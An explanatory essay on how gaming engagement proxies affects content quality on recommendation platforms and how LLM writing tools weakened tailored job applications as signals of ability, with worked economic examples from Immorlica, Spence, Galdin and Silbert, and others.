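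Users' tolerance for gaming has a larger effect. If t is 3, users accept three units of gaming with each unit of quality. When γ is 0.5, this tolerance leads creators to spend more on gaming than on quality, and with two creators expected quality falls from 0.44 to 0.27. If gaming is free, expected quality stays at 0.67 despite the extra tolerance.

The baseline α matters in a similar way. If α and t are both 1, users will accept one unit of gaming with no quality at all. With γ at 0.5, each of two creators produces no quality half the time, and the expected quality watched is 0.14. If gaming is free, both creators add the extra unit and then compete on quality as before, so the expected quality watched is again 0.67. Once γ × t × α reaches 1, creators put all their effort into gaming and quality is zero. Further increases in γ cannot lower it, so the strict decrease in Theorem 4 holds only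 up to that point.

A negative α means users want some quality before they will watch anything. If α is −0.5, an item needs a quality of at least 0.5, and each of two creators makes nothing half the time, so a quarter of the time the user has nothing to watch. The theorems require α to be above −1 because otherwise even the minimum acceptable quality would cost as much as a recommendation is worth.

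Theorems 4 and 5 describe an equilibrium in which all creators follow the same strategy. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this is the only such equilibrium if gaming costs something and users are identical. They do not prove this for free gaming. Equilibria in which creators follow different strategies also exist. In the one where a third creator makes nothing, the other two produce the same quality as in a two-creator market, so a higher gaming cost still lowers quality.

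### Users must be able to refuse

Free gaming preserves quality in this model only because users refuse items with too much gaming. If users watched whatever the platform recommended, creators would get all their engagement from gaming and produce no quality as long as γ was below 1. With γ at 0.5, for example, two creators would each choose an amount of gaming between 0 and 2. A small increase in γ would not lower quality, which would already be 0, and raising γ above 1 would increase quality to 0.67. If gaming were free, there would be no equilibrium, because each creator could always add a little more gaming than the other.

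In the model, users know how good an item is before they watch it, though Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always judge this. The assumption is hardest to accept for deceptive thumbnails, which work because people discover the truth only after clicking. In the paper's YouTube example, the condition instead means that a user who has a bad experience leaves the platform. The threat of losing users could limit gaming too, but only if people do leave when gaming outweighs quality, rather than getting annoyed and clicking on the next video.

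The platform must also know which items each user would refuse, so it can leave them out before ranking the rest. The paper suggests that a platform could estimate this by predicting clicks. This would work for offensive posts that users can recognise and skip, but not for videos with misleading thumbnails, which get clicks from people who would not have wanted the video.

### Evidence from Twitter

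Immorlica and colleagues looked for the pattern in Theorem 3 using data from a survey of Twitter users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran the survey in February 2023 and reported it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They asked people about the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. 806 people completed 1,730 surveys, as each person could take part up to four times. *Clickbait vs. Quality* gives 1,730 as the number of participants.

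Readers rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Immorlica and colleagues used this rating to measure gaming, reasoning that angry posts attract engagement but make users worse off. They used the number of favourites (likes) to measure quality. They then calculated rank correlations, which would be 1 if angrier tweets always had more favourites and 0 if angrier tweets tended to have neither more nor fewer.

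| Feed | All tweets | Political tweets | Non-political tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All six correlations are positive, and all but the smallest are statistically significant, but they are weak. Even with a correlation of 0.138, differences in anger account for only about 2% of the variation in how tweets rank by favourites. In the model with identical users, the correlation between gaming and quality would be 1. The researchers suggest that people may use the anger scale differently, which would weaken the correlation. Differences in how much gaming users tolerate could also weaken it.

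The significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are, because they treat each rating as independent even though 169 people completed the survey four times and the same accounts appear repeatedly. Milli and colleagues counted 1,387 appearances by Elon Musk's tweets in the engagement-based feeds. In those feeds, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for either political or non-political tweets alone, which suggests that it arises partly because political tweets are both angrier and more popular.

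A more serious problem is that favourites are a form of engagement. In the model, gaming raises engagement directly, so angry tweets could collect more favourites even if they were no better than other tweets. Suppose creators chose quality and gaming independently, with both spread evenly over the same range. The correlation between quality and gaming would be 0, but the correlation between gaming and engagement would be about 0.71. A positive correlation between anger and favourites therefore does not show that angry tweets have higher quality.

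Favourites also depend on how many people have had a chance to see a tweet. The median tweet in the engagement-based feeds was 15 hours old and had 744 favourites, compared with 92 minutes and 39 favourites in the chronological feeds. An account with millions of followers also tends to get more favourites than a small one for a tweet of the same quality.

Milli and colleagues also asked readers whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Although the median number of favourites was 19 times higher in the engagement-based feeds, readers valued the tweets in those feeds only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. They valued the political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feeds, and these tweets were considerably angrier. The results cast doubt on favourites as a measure of what users value. They don't show that the angry tweets were of low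 quality as the model defines it, since gaming can make a high-quality item unpleasant to read.

Even with a good measure of quality, a positive correlation would not show why gaming and quality go together. In the model, creators add quality so that users will put up with the gaming. But skilled creators might be better at both, or emotional posts might get more favourites whatever their quality. Immorlica and colleagues also found positive correlations for many other emotions, including positive ones. Their model does not explain the correlations for positive emotions, because a happier tweet need not be worse for the reader.

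The Twitter data do not test Theorem 4 either, because they contain no change in the cost of gaming. In the two-creator example, gaming equals quality whether γ is 0.1 or 0.9, so the correlation would be the same even though the quality of what people watch would be very different. To test the theorem, researchers would need to observe creators before and after the cost of gaming rose, and to measure quality by something other than engagement, such as hours spent on reporting and fact-checking.

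## Quality, engagement and user welfare come apart

When gaming is free, creators put as much effort into quality as they would if the platform ranked by quality, but users may not benefit from that effort. Immorlica and colleagues therefore also compare ranking rules by the engagement that comes from what people watch, and by user welfare, the average utility users get from watching. A user who does something else still gets a utility of 0.

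### One contest, three measures

Suppose again that there are two creators, gaming is free and every user has a tolerance of 1, but let the baseline α be 1. The utility of an item to a user is now q − g + 1, so an item with no quality and no gaming is worth 1. The platform could rank items by engagement, rank them by quality, or pick at random from the items the user would accept.

| Rule | Expected quality watched | Expected engagement | User welfare | Average profit per creator |
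|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by engagement | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank by quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the platform ranks by engagement, a creator who makes an item of quality 0.5 can add up to 1.5 units of gaming before users refuse it. Gaming costs nothing and improves the item's rank, so the creator adds all 1.5 units, and the user is then indifferent between watching and leaving. If the platform ranks by quality, the creator adds no gaming, and the same item is worth 1.5 to the user. If the platform recommends items at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so creators make items with no quality and no gaming.

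Creators add gaming until users are indifferent between staying and leaving, so users' welfare depends on their alternatives. If a rival service improved by 1, α would fall to 0 and each creator would have to remove one unit of gaming. Users would still be indifferent, but both options would be worth 1 more to them.

Raising the cost of gaming can also move quality and welfare in opposite directions. The next table shows results for ranking by engagement with α = 1. Its last row uses a value of γ beyond the paper's range.

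| Unit cost of gaming (γ) | Expected quality watched | Expected engagement | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When gaming takes effort, creators sometimes make items with no quality and less gaming than users would accept, so users keep part of the baseline value. Immorlica and colleagues recommend publishing the ranking rule because it makes gaming easier. Here, publishing it would therefore raise quality but slightly reduce welfare. If α is 0 or less, welfare is 0 for any γ below 1.

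### An audience with different tolerances

Even the result for quality depends on users having similar tolerances. Suppose half the users have a tolerance of 1 and the other half a tolerance of 2, with α still at 1 and gaming still free. A creator can now make, at no cost, an item with no quality and two units of gaming, which the tolerant half will accept. To reach the same engagement with an item that everyone accepts, the creator needs a quality of 0.5.

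In equilibrium, each creator targets the less tolerant users half the time, with quality between 0 and 0.5, and the tolerant users the other half, with quality between 0 and 0.25. The expected quality of what users watch falls from 0.67 to 0.20. It would still be 0.67 under ranking by quality, because no creator would game the ranking and users' tolerance for gaming would have no effect.

Quality falls because creators no longer always compete for the same users. Each makes an average profit of 0.25, which competition would have led them to spend on quality if users were identical. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at the tolerant users, and the less tolerant users have nothing they are willing to watch. If the tolerances are 1 and 1.2 instead, competition is almost as intense as with identical users, and the average profit is only 0.05.

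Proposition 6 extends this to N groups of equal size whose tolerances are "well-separated", meaning that one plus each group's tolerance is at least (1 + 1/N) times one plus the tolerance of the group below. For any N of 2 or more, there is an audience of this kind for which free gaming gives an expected quality of at most 1/N, while ranking by quality gives 2/3. In the paper's construction with ten groups, tolerances run from almost 0 to about 1.4, and expected quality under free gaming is at most 0.1. Other mixed audiences may not have this effect.

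### When ranking by engagement yields less engagement

For any fixed set of items, a platform gets the most engagement by ranking them by engagement. But the ranking rule also affects which items creators make, so another rule could produce more engagement.

In the linear model with identical users, ranking by engagement yields at least as much engagement as ranking by quality (Proposition 8). The same can be true of a mixed audience. When users have tolerances of 1 and 2, ranking by engagement yields engagement of 1.70, most of it from gaming, compared with 0.67 for ranking by quality.

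Theorem 7 shows that the comparison can reverse when users differ but none tolerates much gaming. Suppose half the users tolerate almost no gaming and half have a tolerance of 0.5. Expected quality is again 0.20, but creators can't make up for it with gaming, so engagement is only 0.41, while ranking by quality still gives 0.67. Immorlica and colleagues prove the theorem for a large number of groups of users, with tolerances from almost 0 to about 1.7. As the number of groups grows, quality approaches 0, and their formulas imply that engagement is at most about 0.62. Their numerical estimates suggest that the result holds for this kind of audience with as few as two groups.

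They suggest that a platform that earns money from engagement might therefore do better to rank by a rough measure of quality, such as occasional user feedback. The theorem assumes that the platform measures quality perfectly, so it does not show how accurate the feedback would have to be.

### When random recommendations serve users better

Theorem 9 covers identical users and any γ from 0 up to 1. If α is positive, users are worse off when the platform ranks by engagement than when it recommends at random. If α is 0 or negative, welfare is 0 under both rules.

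Random recommendations do well in the first case only because an item made with no effort is already worth watching. This might be true of friends' holiday photos but is less likely for documentaries. If α is −0.25, two creators facing random recommendations each produce a quality of 0.25, which is just enough to make their items worth watching, so users gain nothing.

Propositions 10 and 11 use a watch-time version of the model, where creators can add either substance or "moreishness", which keeps people watching after they have stopped enjoying the content. An item made with no effort is worth almost nothing to users with a tolerance near 0, and more to users with a higher tolerance.

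Suppose gaming is free and half the users tolerate almost none of it. The formulas in the proof imply that ranking by engagement gives users at least 11% more utility than random recommendations if the other half have a tolerance of 0.1, but at most 37.5% as much if their tolerance is 0.5 or more.

The difference arises because users gain only from items made for people less tolerant than themselves. When two groups of users have similar tolerances, creators often try to attract both with high-quality items that contain very little gaming, which benefits the more tolerant group. When the tolerances are far apart, creators make separate items for the more tolerant group, with as much gaming as that group will accept.

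### If users cannot judge items in advance

Welfare can't fall below 0 in these examples, because users can judge an item perfectly before watching it and refuse a bad one. Suppose instead that half the users watch whatever the platform recommends. Let gaming be free up to a limit of 5 units, and let α and the other users' tolerance both equal 1.

For creators, a user who can't judge is like one with a very high tolerance, so the calculation for tolerances of 1 and 2 applies again and gives an expected quality of 0.20. If only a fifth of users can't judge, expected quality is 0.45. But these users don't like gaming, and when they make up half the audience, they lose an average of 2.9 each by watching.

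People may also be able to judge quality but find that it isn't worth the effort. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) models viewers who can either spend effort to find good items or watch items at random. Producers can either spend resources to make a good item or make a bad one without spending any, and they earn the same per view either way. Over time, viewers and producers copy whichever strategy is working better.

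In one of their examples, there are 20 items, viewers have time for 10, and a good item is worth 1 more than a bad one. Selecting helps most when half the items are good, because a selective viewer then sees ten good items while a passive one sees five. The most a viewer can gain is therefore 5. If selecting costs 10, viewers stop doing it and producers stop making good items. In general, quality collapses for certain if

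mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) < c_A,

where m is the number of items, σ is the share that a viewer has time for, b_H and b_L are the values of good and bad items, and c_A is the cost of selecting. Producers' costs and earnings don't appear in this condition.

In another example, a good item is worth 3 more than a bad one and selecting costs only 2. The model can then settle with 93% of producers making good items, although only about 4% of viewers are selective. As the cost of selecting rises to 15, the share of good items falls to 50%, and any further rise causes a collapse. Halving the cost of making a good item leaves the share at 93% but halves the number of selective viewers needed to sustain it. Even with these favourable costs, quality collapses if too few viewers start out selective and too few producers start out making good items.

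The model has no recommendation algorithm, so it doesn't cover platforms that select items for viewers. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) does. In that paper's model, viewers can't judge an item until they have spent time on it, but the platform can give more exposure to creators whose items turn out to be better. This gives creators a reason to produce quality even though viewers can't choose individual items. However, the paper doesn't model gaming, so this result depends on the platform having accurate information about quality.

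### If the platform doesn't filter

Immorlica and colleagues also assume that the platform never recommends an item the user would refuse. If all users are the same and creators earn nothing when a user refuses, creators have little reason to make such items. This filtering matters much more when users differ.

Suppose that, in the example with tolerances of 1 and 2, the platform showed everyone the most engaging item. It would choose an item made for the tolerant users over one made for everyone, even when showing it to people who would refuse it. Both creators would therefore make items only for the tolerant users. These users would watch items with an expected quality of 0.33, and the other half would watch nothing.

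In Chen and colleagues' model, a platform maximising advertising revenue shows some viewers content that isn't worth their time. The extra exposure encourages the creator to work harder, which benefits other viewers who value that content more. Viewers can stop scrolling at any point but can't reject individual items, so unwanted content can reach them as long as the feed as a whole is worth watching.

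### If creators differ in skill

When creators differ in skill but users are identical, free gaming of the proxy still leads to the same expected quality as ranking by quality. But the level of quality can change unexpectedly.

Suppose one of two creators can produce quality at half the usual cost. The other is now at a disadvantage and produces nothing half the time. The skilled creator can then win without working harder, and the expected quality of what users watch falls from 0.67 to 0.58. If both creators had the lower cost, expected quality would be 1.33.

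In Chen and colleagues' model, the platform excludes the least able creators because getting good content from them would require too much of viewers' attention. It shows the most able creators' content even to viewers interested in other topics.

### If gaming is not the cheaper route

Creators stop gaming once it costs more than quality, whether or not users can judge items. User welfare then also matches the result of ranking by quality, as in the example with α = 1 and γ = 1.2. Because this depends on relative cost, raising the cost of gaming can have the same effect as lowering the cost of quality.

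### Cheaper gaming, cheaper content and weaker judgement

New technology could lower the cost of gaming, lower the cost of all content, or make it harder for users to tell good items from bad. The table compares these three changes in the two-creator model, with a tolerance of 1, a baseline of 0 and ranking by engagement. A recommendation is still worth 1 to a creator.

| Situation | Cost per unit of quality | Cost per unit of gaming | Expected quality watched | User welfare |
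|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Only gaming becomes cheaper | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All content becomes cheaper | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Users can no longer judge | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.33 |
| All content becomes cheaper and users can no longer judge | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −2.67 |

When the cost of producing all content halves, creators spend as much as before and produce twice as much quality and gaming. This doubles the quality if users can refuse bad items, but doubles the harm if they can't.

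*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a fall in production costs that does harm without any gaming. Creators can make an item by hand in their own niche, at a cost, or have an AI system generate one for free. The niche of an AI-generated item is random, with some niches more likely than others. AI and human items within a niche are equally good.

Suppose there are two niches with equal numbers of viewers and creators, an item made by hand costs 0.8, and the platform takes no commission. In the model, engagement in each niche depends on the square root of viewers times items. Without AI, each creator works by hand, earns 1 and makes a profit of 0.2. If the AI system produces 80% of its items in the first niche, every creator switches to it and earns about 0.95 at no cost. Total engagement falls by about 5%, because the first niche has too many items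 and the second too few.

This loss depends on creators being unable to direct the AI system. An item in the neglected niche earns 1.58, twice as much as one in the crowded niche, so creators who could choose their niche would have a strong reason to choose the neglected one. Chaimanowong leaves out creators who use AI as an assistant and adapt the results, because this also takes effort.

In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) study a platform that can require creators to label AI-generated content but can't always detect those who don't. Viewers value labelled items less, and they penalise creators whom the platform catches hiding their use of AI. Requiring labels is best for the platform only when both the value of AI content and its cost savings are moderate. When AI content is very good, the requirement discourages some of the best of it, because the label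 shows viewers how a creator made an item but not whether it is worth watching.

Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI makes being selective take more effort, because people have more material to search through. But a larger supply can also make selecting more worthwhile. In their model, a viewer with time for ten items can see at most five more good ones by selecting from 20 items than without selecting, but up to 9.5 more when there are 200 items. If selecting was only just worthwhile before the increase, the effort it takes would have to rise by more than 90% before the larger supply was certain to make quality collapse.

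## Signals that work because they are costly

Gaming that costs nothing can leave quality unharmed when creators compete for attention, but it makes a job application worthless as a signal of ability. A signal is an action from which others infer something they cannot observe. An employer can learn from an application only if copying it would be too costly for the applicants the employer wants to avoid.

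### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) treats hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because an employer has to choose workers before knowing how productive they are. In the standard version of the model, as Kurlat and Scheuer describe it, education is pure waste but is more costly for less productive workers, so more productive workers can use it to stand out.

Suppose a callback from an employer to discuss a job is worth $30 to any applicant. A tailored application costs an able worker $15 in time and effort, and a less able worker $45. If the employer calls back only people who send tailored applications, an able worker gains $15 by sending one, while a less able worker would lose $15. Only able workers send them, so the employer is right to treat a tailored application as a sign of ability. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because workers of different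 ability choose different actions.

Now suppose a writing tool cuts both costs to $1. If tailored applications still earned callbacks, a less able worker would gain $29 by sending one, so everyone would send one. The employer would then learn nothing about ability from them. If a fifth of all applicants are able, a fifth of those who send tailored applications would be too.

Workers may still pay the $1, because an employer who expects everyone to send a tailored application may take a generic one as a bad sign. If the employer ignored applications, nobody would write them, and the employer would know just as little about the workers.

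### Imitation has to cost more than it gains

Let V be the value of a callback, c_A the cost of a tailored application to an able worker and c_L the cost to a less able one. Only the able write if

c_A < V < c_L.

The table applies this to a callback worth $30.

| Cost to an able worker | Cost to a less able worker | Who writes | Employer can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $45 | Able workers | Yes |
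| $1 | $45 | Able workers | Yes |
| $15 | $15 | Everyone | No |
| $1 | $1 | Everyone | No |
| $40 | $45 | Nobody | No |

Able workers don't need to pay much for the signal to work. Cutting the application's cost for able workers from $15 to $1, while keeping it at $45 for less able workers, saves each able worker $14 and leaves the application just as informative. A high cost alone doesn't help, since an application that costs everyone $15 is as uninformative as one that costs everyone $1.

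An employer can sometimes respond to a cheaper signal by asking for more of it. Suppose each unit of tailoring costs an able worker $15 and a less able one $45. If a callback is worth $30 to each of them, the able worker will supply up to 2 units and the less able one up to 2/3 of a unit, so the employer can separate them by asking for any amount in between. If a tool halves both costs, the employer has to ask for between 1 1/3 and 4 units instead. The least an able worker must spend to stand out is still about $10, so the tool saves able workers nothing, and the employer can still tell the two apart.

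If the tool instead cuts the cost to $1 per unit for everyone, both kinds of worker will supply up to 30 units, so no requirement separates them. The signal also fails if the employer can't ask for more because applications are already as closely tailored as they can be. Halving the original costs to $7.50 and $22.50 is then enough to make everyone write one.

### Honest signals in animals

Biologists have argued over whether honest signals must be costly. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that features such as the peacock's train are handicaps, which demonstrate a male's genetic quality to potential mates because they make him less likely to survive. Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to confirm the idea. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, he concluded that any character which signals quality "must be a handicap".

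Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's explanation. Grafen's equations restrict the marginal cost of a signal, which is the added cost of signalling slightly more, but don't require the total cost to an honest animal to be high. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, had already constructed examples of honest signals with no cost in two games where the two sides' interests conflict, Grafen's and one by Charles Godfray about chicks begging their parents for food. They recommended that researchers test the theory by measuring what an animal would lose by departing from the equilibrium, rather than the cost of its signal at equilibrium.

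Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general formula. Suppose a parent wants to give a chick ẑ grams of food, where ẑ depends on how hungry the chick is. The chick begs for z grams, which have a benefit of B(z). Honest begging is stable if, for z close to ẑ, the begging itself changes the chick's fitness by

T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)²,

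where ε is positive. The middle term cancels the gain from asking for slightly more, and the last term makes any departure from honesty a loss.

If each gram is worth 3 to the chick, ẑ is 10 and ε is 1, a chick that begs for 12 grams gains 6 from the extra food but loses 10 from the extra begging, so it ends up 4 worse off than if it had been honest. This comparison doesn't depend on D, the effect of honest begging on the chick's fitness. D can be negative, zero or positive. If it is positive, the chick benefits from begging whatever the parent does. The formula shows that honest signals can exist without reducing the signaller's fitness, but not how common such signals are in nature.

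When a signal costs every sender the same, honest senders must bear that cost too. If food is worth 30 to a hungry chick and 10 to a well-fed one, begging must cost more than 10 to deter the well-fed chick, and the hungry chick bears the same cost. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes a similar result in the biologist John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child signals how needy it is. Complete honesty is stable in that game only if the signal is fairly costly to the child.

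### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative if the sender has no reason to lie. Suppose an employer has one job building a website and another repairing a database, and pays only for work that succeeds. A web designer who claimed to be a database expert would get a job they couldn't finish, so the employer can believe applicants who state their speciality. But if the employer asks how good they are, they will all claim to be very good.

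Shared interests therefore satisfy the same condition as costly signals, that imitation must cost more than it gains, because a liar gains nothing when interests are shared. Free messages can also remain informative when interests partly conflict. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* cites work in which this happens because both sides care enough about coordinating, and adds a model in which they don't care enough but meet repeatedly.

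Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, apply a similar distinction to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT. LLMs make writing easier, which can improve the information people send when they write to inform, such as when a worker explains which kinds of job they want. But when people write to persuade, as applicants do when many compete for the same job, easier writing can destroy the signal.

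### Applications on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert studied persuasion on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They split the data at ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

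To measure tailoring, an LLM compared each proposal with the job post and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria concern tailoring, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands the task. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring points count double, but a proposal gets no tailoring points if it is almost identical to another by the same worker. The total is rescaled to a range of 0 to 18. A flawless proposal that a worker sends unchanged to every employer scores 5.1, which is close to the average before ChatGPT.

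The researchers also measured how long each worker took between opening the job post and applying, which averaged only 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT. A worker's proposals tended to score higher when that worker took longer. Among workers who got the job, those who had taken longer were more likely to complete it with a five-star rating. Employers could see the proposal but not how long it took, so a tailored proposal was useful evidence of effort.

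Employers responded to this evidence. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with the same increase in a worker's chance of being hired as a bid about $26 lower. By the last four months of the data, the equivalent bid reduction had fallen to about $15. Scores had also stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job and receive a five-star rating.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool that wrote proposals for them. The standard deviation of proposal scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6, unlike in the example with the $1 tool, where all applications become equally tailored. Proposals written with the AI tool later averaged 11.9, while many others remained generic. Employers could still tell good proposals from bad ones, but a good proposal was no longer evidence that its sender had made an effort. Among proposals written with the tool, those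 that took longer scored lower on average.

### Simulating a market without signals

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up hiring less able workers. Ability isn't directly observable, and LLMs may also have changed the work itself. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market and estimated it using only data from before ChatGPT. In the model, an effort of e costs a worker of ability a

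e²/(2·exp(a)).

Each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into a proposal, and the proposal's score depends on effort and chance. Doubling the effort quadruples its cost, and the same effort is less costly for more able workers.

The model estimates workers' ability from their behaviour. It assumes that workers find effort easy, and are able, if they put a lot of effort into a proposal given how much this improves their chances of being hired and what they would earn. Employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher. The estimated correlation between ability and the proposal's score is 0.55. Workers' reputation, country and speed in finding the job post together explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

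The figure of 0.55 depends on the assumption that able workers find effort easier. A mediocre worker with a free afternoon might also spend longer on a proposal, and the model would count that worker as able. Effort did predict good work, as measured by five-star ratings, which gives the assumption some independent support.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without signals. In the simulation, workers compete on price alone, and employers judge their ability only from reputation and other visible characteristics.

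| Outcome | Change without signals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Share of jobs for which the employer hires someone | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | Less than +1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Workers' surplus is what they earn minus the cost of applying and of doing the work. Able workers lose out partly because they can no longer prove their ability and partly because they tend to need higher pay, which hurts them when employers choose on price. Among the most able fifth, those who need the most pay get hired 24% less often. Employers hire less able people but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

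The simulation is a counterfactual built on data from before language models, so none of these figures measures what happened after ChatGPT. It removes signalling completely and keeps everything else the same, including workers' productivity and the jobs employers post. In the real market after ChatGPT, tailoring kept some of its influence, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The share of filled jobs that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%, although one might expect it to rise when employers have little besides price to judge by. This doesn't refute the model, because the lowest bidder also had more rivals than before.

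### How employers responded to the writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) study what happened when Freelancer.com launched its writing tool. Only workers on certain membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. The data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. After the launch, workers used the tool for 16.8% of all applications.

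Cui and colleagues measure tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between an application and the job post. They estimate the effect of access to the tool using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among workers without access from the change among workers who gained it. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. The gain from access was smaller for workers who already tailored their applications well, so the tool narrowed the differences that the signal depended on.

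Access also seems to have raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, but this estimate holds only if the two groups would have followed almost exactly the same trend without access.

The study's main finding comes from a simpler comparison of all applications before and after the launch. One standard deviation more tailoring was associated with a callback rate about 0.49 percentage points higher before the launch and 0.24 points higher after it. Cui and colleagues describe this as a 52% fall in the correlation between tailoring and callbacks, although they measure the slope of the relationship. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The tool may not account for the whole decline, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model for ChatGPT, a month before the launch.

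The slope fell by 70% for applications written with the tool, but also by 36% for those written without it. Employers couldn't be sure who had written what, so workers who still did their own tailoring got less credit for it. The slope fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch, compared with 29% among the rest.

Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews on the platform, became 22% stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for the lost signal, because it explains little of the variation in ability in Galdin and Silbert's estimates.

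Even so, Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. These results cover only the first five months, and completion doesn't show that the work was done well. The lost signal may also have mattered little even before the launch, when tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks, although shared words are a crude measure of how well an application fits a job.

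Effort spent editing still seems to matter. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute, but when the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44% for applications written with the tool. Workers may spend longer on jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the offers. But if employers can recognise a carefully edited draft, editing could become a costly signal.

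### Saved effort and lost information

Cheaper writing also saves workers effort. Suppose 100 people apply in the opening example, 20 of them able, and employers make 20 callbacks. Before the tool, the 20 able workers spend a total of $300 on their applications. Afterwards, all 100 workers spend $1 each, which saves $200 overall. But employers now have to choose at random, so they call back only 4 able workers on average instead of 20. If an able worker is worth $12.50 more to an employer than a less able one, the loss equals the saving. If the difference is greater, the tool does more harm than good.

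The tool lowers an able worker's expected gain from $15 to $5, because a callback is no longer certain, and raises a less able worker's from $0 to $5. Workers as a group gain and employers lose. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, however, workers lose because they cut their prices to compete.

Applicants on Freelancer.com had little writing effort to save. At 1.47 minutes each, the 29 applications for an average job took about 43 minutes. Even though the simulation counts all of the writing effort as saved, total surplus falls by 1%.

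The balance could be different for a signal that takes more time or money to acquire. If students spent years on a degree that taught them nothing, a quicker way to get the same certificate would save far more. Information about ability is also worth less if it doesn't change what people produce. If each worker would produce the same amount in any job, a signal could raise some workers' pay at the expense of others without raising total output.

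### Why the saved effort doesn't help employers

Competing creators who save money on gaming the proxy spend it on quality, but a programmer who saves time on applications doesn't become a better programmer. An application can only reveal ability, so when applications take less time, the employer loses information without getting better programmers.

A proxy can stay informative even when gaming it is equally easy for everyone. If websites whose scores already differed all inflate them by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. The two kinds of job applicant, however, would send the same generic letter if nobody rewarded tailoring. Their applications differ only because tailoring takes one kind more effort than the other, so a tool that makes it equally easy for both leaves the employer unable to tell them apart by their applications.

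On Freelancer.com, the time workers spent on an application predicted five-star work almost as well after ChatGPT's release as before. This may be because reading a job post carefully prepares a worker for the job, in which case a tool that replaces the reading could also make the work worse. Or careful people may both read and work carefully. The time they spend would then still indicate how good they are, but employers can't see that time and can no longer infer it from the proposal.

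## When gaming is cheaper for some than for others

Unlike tailored job applications, many proxies, such as test scores, would differ between agents even if nobody gamed them. If some agents can game such a proxy more easily than others, this can do harm, because they may score higher than better agents.

### How higher stakes reverse a ranking

Suppose an agent gains s for each extra point of score, and inflating the score by x points costs kx²/2. The agent then does best by inflating the score by s/k points, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. Agent A has a true score of 60 and a k of 1, while agent B has a true score of 70 and a k of 4.

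| Stakes (s) | A's reported score | B's reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 8 | 68 | 72 |
| 16 | 76 | 74 |

The order reverses once s passes 13.3. Neither agent's true score has changed, but A responds to each increase in the stakes four times as strongly as B.

Halving every k has the same effect on scores as doubling the stakes. If s stays at 8 and a new tool cuts k to 0.5 for A and 2 for B, they report 76 and 74. So a tool that makes gaming easier for everyone by the same proportion can still put agents in the wrong order.

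If A and B had the same k, their order would never change. With a k of 0.1 and stakes of 16, each would add 160 points, and they would report 220 and 230. The average inflation would be 16 times as large as in the last row of the table, but B would still be 10 points ahead. In this case the order depends more on the spread of gaming costs than on their level.

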